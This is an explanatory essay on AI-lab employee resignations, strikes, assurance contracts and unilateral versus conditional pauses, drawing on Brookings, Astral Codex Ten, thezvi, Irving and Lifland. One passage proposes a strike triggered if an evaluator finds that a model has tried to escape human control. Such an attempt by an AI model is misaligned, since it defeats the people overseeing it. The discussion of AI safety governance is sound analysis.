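At first, Coxon decided only that he could no longer take part. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he then concluded that resigning could itself be useful. Giving up a well-paid job made his warning more credible, and his posts received tens of millions of views.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the sign-up page for the October walkout, quotes a line from Hubinger's reply to Coxon. The line gives a senior employee's estimate of the danger, and it reached a mass campaign because Coxon had resigned in public. It is hard to say whether this lowered the probability of catastrophe.

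*AI #189*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a "preference cascade" that autumn, in which people voice opinions they had kept private once they hear others do so. The events it lists include David Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony about AI in New York City. The non-profit Palisade Research also published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Coxon may have encouraged some of these people, but the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many of them, and some might have spoken anyway.

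Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier departure from OpenAI had a more specific result. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing his shares. His refusal supplied evidence about these agreements. Within weeks of journalists reporting on them, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and removed the terms from its departure papers.

People who leave also give up influence. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its members elsewhere. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power, so he may not have given up much. He then joined Anthropic, where he could continue similar work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers he would leave if he did not believe his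 work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Resigning one at a time can also weaken a later pledge. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 research staff would sign a pledge with a threshold of 500. If 30 of them resign first and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't sign, only 490 willing signers remain and the pledge fails. If the resignations also persuade 40 colleagues who wouldn't otherwise have signed, there are 530 and it succeeds. A worried employee who can wait might therefore find out before she leaves whether others would act with her. Astral Codex Ten points out that while she still works there, she could also threaten to resign unless the company makes a particular change.

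Departing staff sometimes start new companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Brookings argues that such companies pressure the old ones by showing that a different approach can work. Each new company also adds a competitor to the race.

### When AI can keep working during a strike

The Brookings essay, written in early 2025, predicts that AI researchers will gain power as AI does. Astral Codex Ten, writing more recently, expects their power to shrink, because AI that improves itself could start making them obsolete as soon as next year. This second view looks stronger now that Claude, by Anthropic's own measure, leads about a quarter of the company's research and development.

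If half of a company's research staff stopped work, its research would slow by 24%, using the worked estimate's exponent of 0.4 on labour. If AI had taken over so much of the work that the exponent fell to 0.1, the same strike would slow research by only 7%. Executives who feared falling behind might give in to the first strike but wait out the second.

The remaining staff could have more power for a while if the company still needs them to choose experiments and check the AI's work. Stopping a project might then take a strike by 50 people instead of 500, and 50 would find it easier to agree. But the company could also win them over more easily, since it would need to persuade or pay only a few.

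Staff who want to use their bargaining power therefore have a reason to act early. But the evidence of danger may be weaker then, and colleagues who would stop work after a serious accident may not do so before one. An assurance contract could partly solve this by naming in advance the event that would trigger a strike. For example, 500 people could agree now to stop work if an outside evaluator finds that a model has tried to escape human control, though this would work only if they still had their jobs by then.

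### Would rivals follow a company that stopped?

One company's carelessness can lower another's safety standards. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that a pause by one company would let less cautious rivals dominate and make the industry less safe, according to The Straits Times. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

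Scott Alexander has made a broader case against what he calls SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which the blogger thezvi summarises in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he believes much of the hope lies with careful companies that reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. If those companies stop, or their most worried employees leave, the race continues without them. thezvi agrees that people should prepare for a failed pause but doubts that a few more resignations would harm those preparations.

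Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the careful companies' plan is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to dominate AI. In both, people who think they are good speed up to get ahead of people they think are bad. If so, a rival that sees Anthropic speeding up has little reason to care whether Anthropic's motive is safety or power, and may speed up in either case.

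Others expect that if one company stopped, its rivals would act differently. If a company closed a business worth billions because it feared human extinction, politicians might take the danger more seriously, and employees at other companies might face questions from their families and each other. No company is known to have done this, so this prediction and the belief that everyone would carry on as before are both guesses.

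Even a small chance that a rival follows can be important. Take the two-company game where the first company to stop lowers the risk by 5 points and the second lowers it by another 55. If there is a 10% chance that the second company follows, the expected reduction from the first company's stopping is 10.5 points (5 plus 10% of 55) instead of 5.

A company could also pause its capability research without committing to stay paused. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much their situation is a pure coordination problem. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that one company halt this research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if others don't follow. Unlike an assurance contract, which takes effect only once enough people have signed, this plan has one company act first.

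That limits what the company loses, but the company needs a way to decide whether its rivals have followed. For example, a rival might cancel a large training run but continue small experiments. Irving accepts that companies aren't used to acting on such ambiguous evidence, and therefore thinks a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to agree to than a simple one.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to countries. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the proposal is serious, and then negotiations. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei, whom Lifland is answering, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

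Amodei says Anthropic influences its rivals by competing with them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits may name a practice mainly to please their new employer. If Amodei is right, a company that stopped competing would lose this influence, because it would no longer be hiring people its rivals want.

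Anthropic has since tried slowing down a little while continuing to compete. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 people from capability teams to alignment and security. For 14 days after training a new model, it will not use that model for capabilities research on the next one.

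The delay doesn't depend on what other companies do, so it is neither an assurance contract nor the pause that Irving proposed. Rivals could use the six weeks to catch up, or delay their own training. Even if they delayed, it would be hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic or responding to the same dangers.
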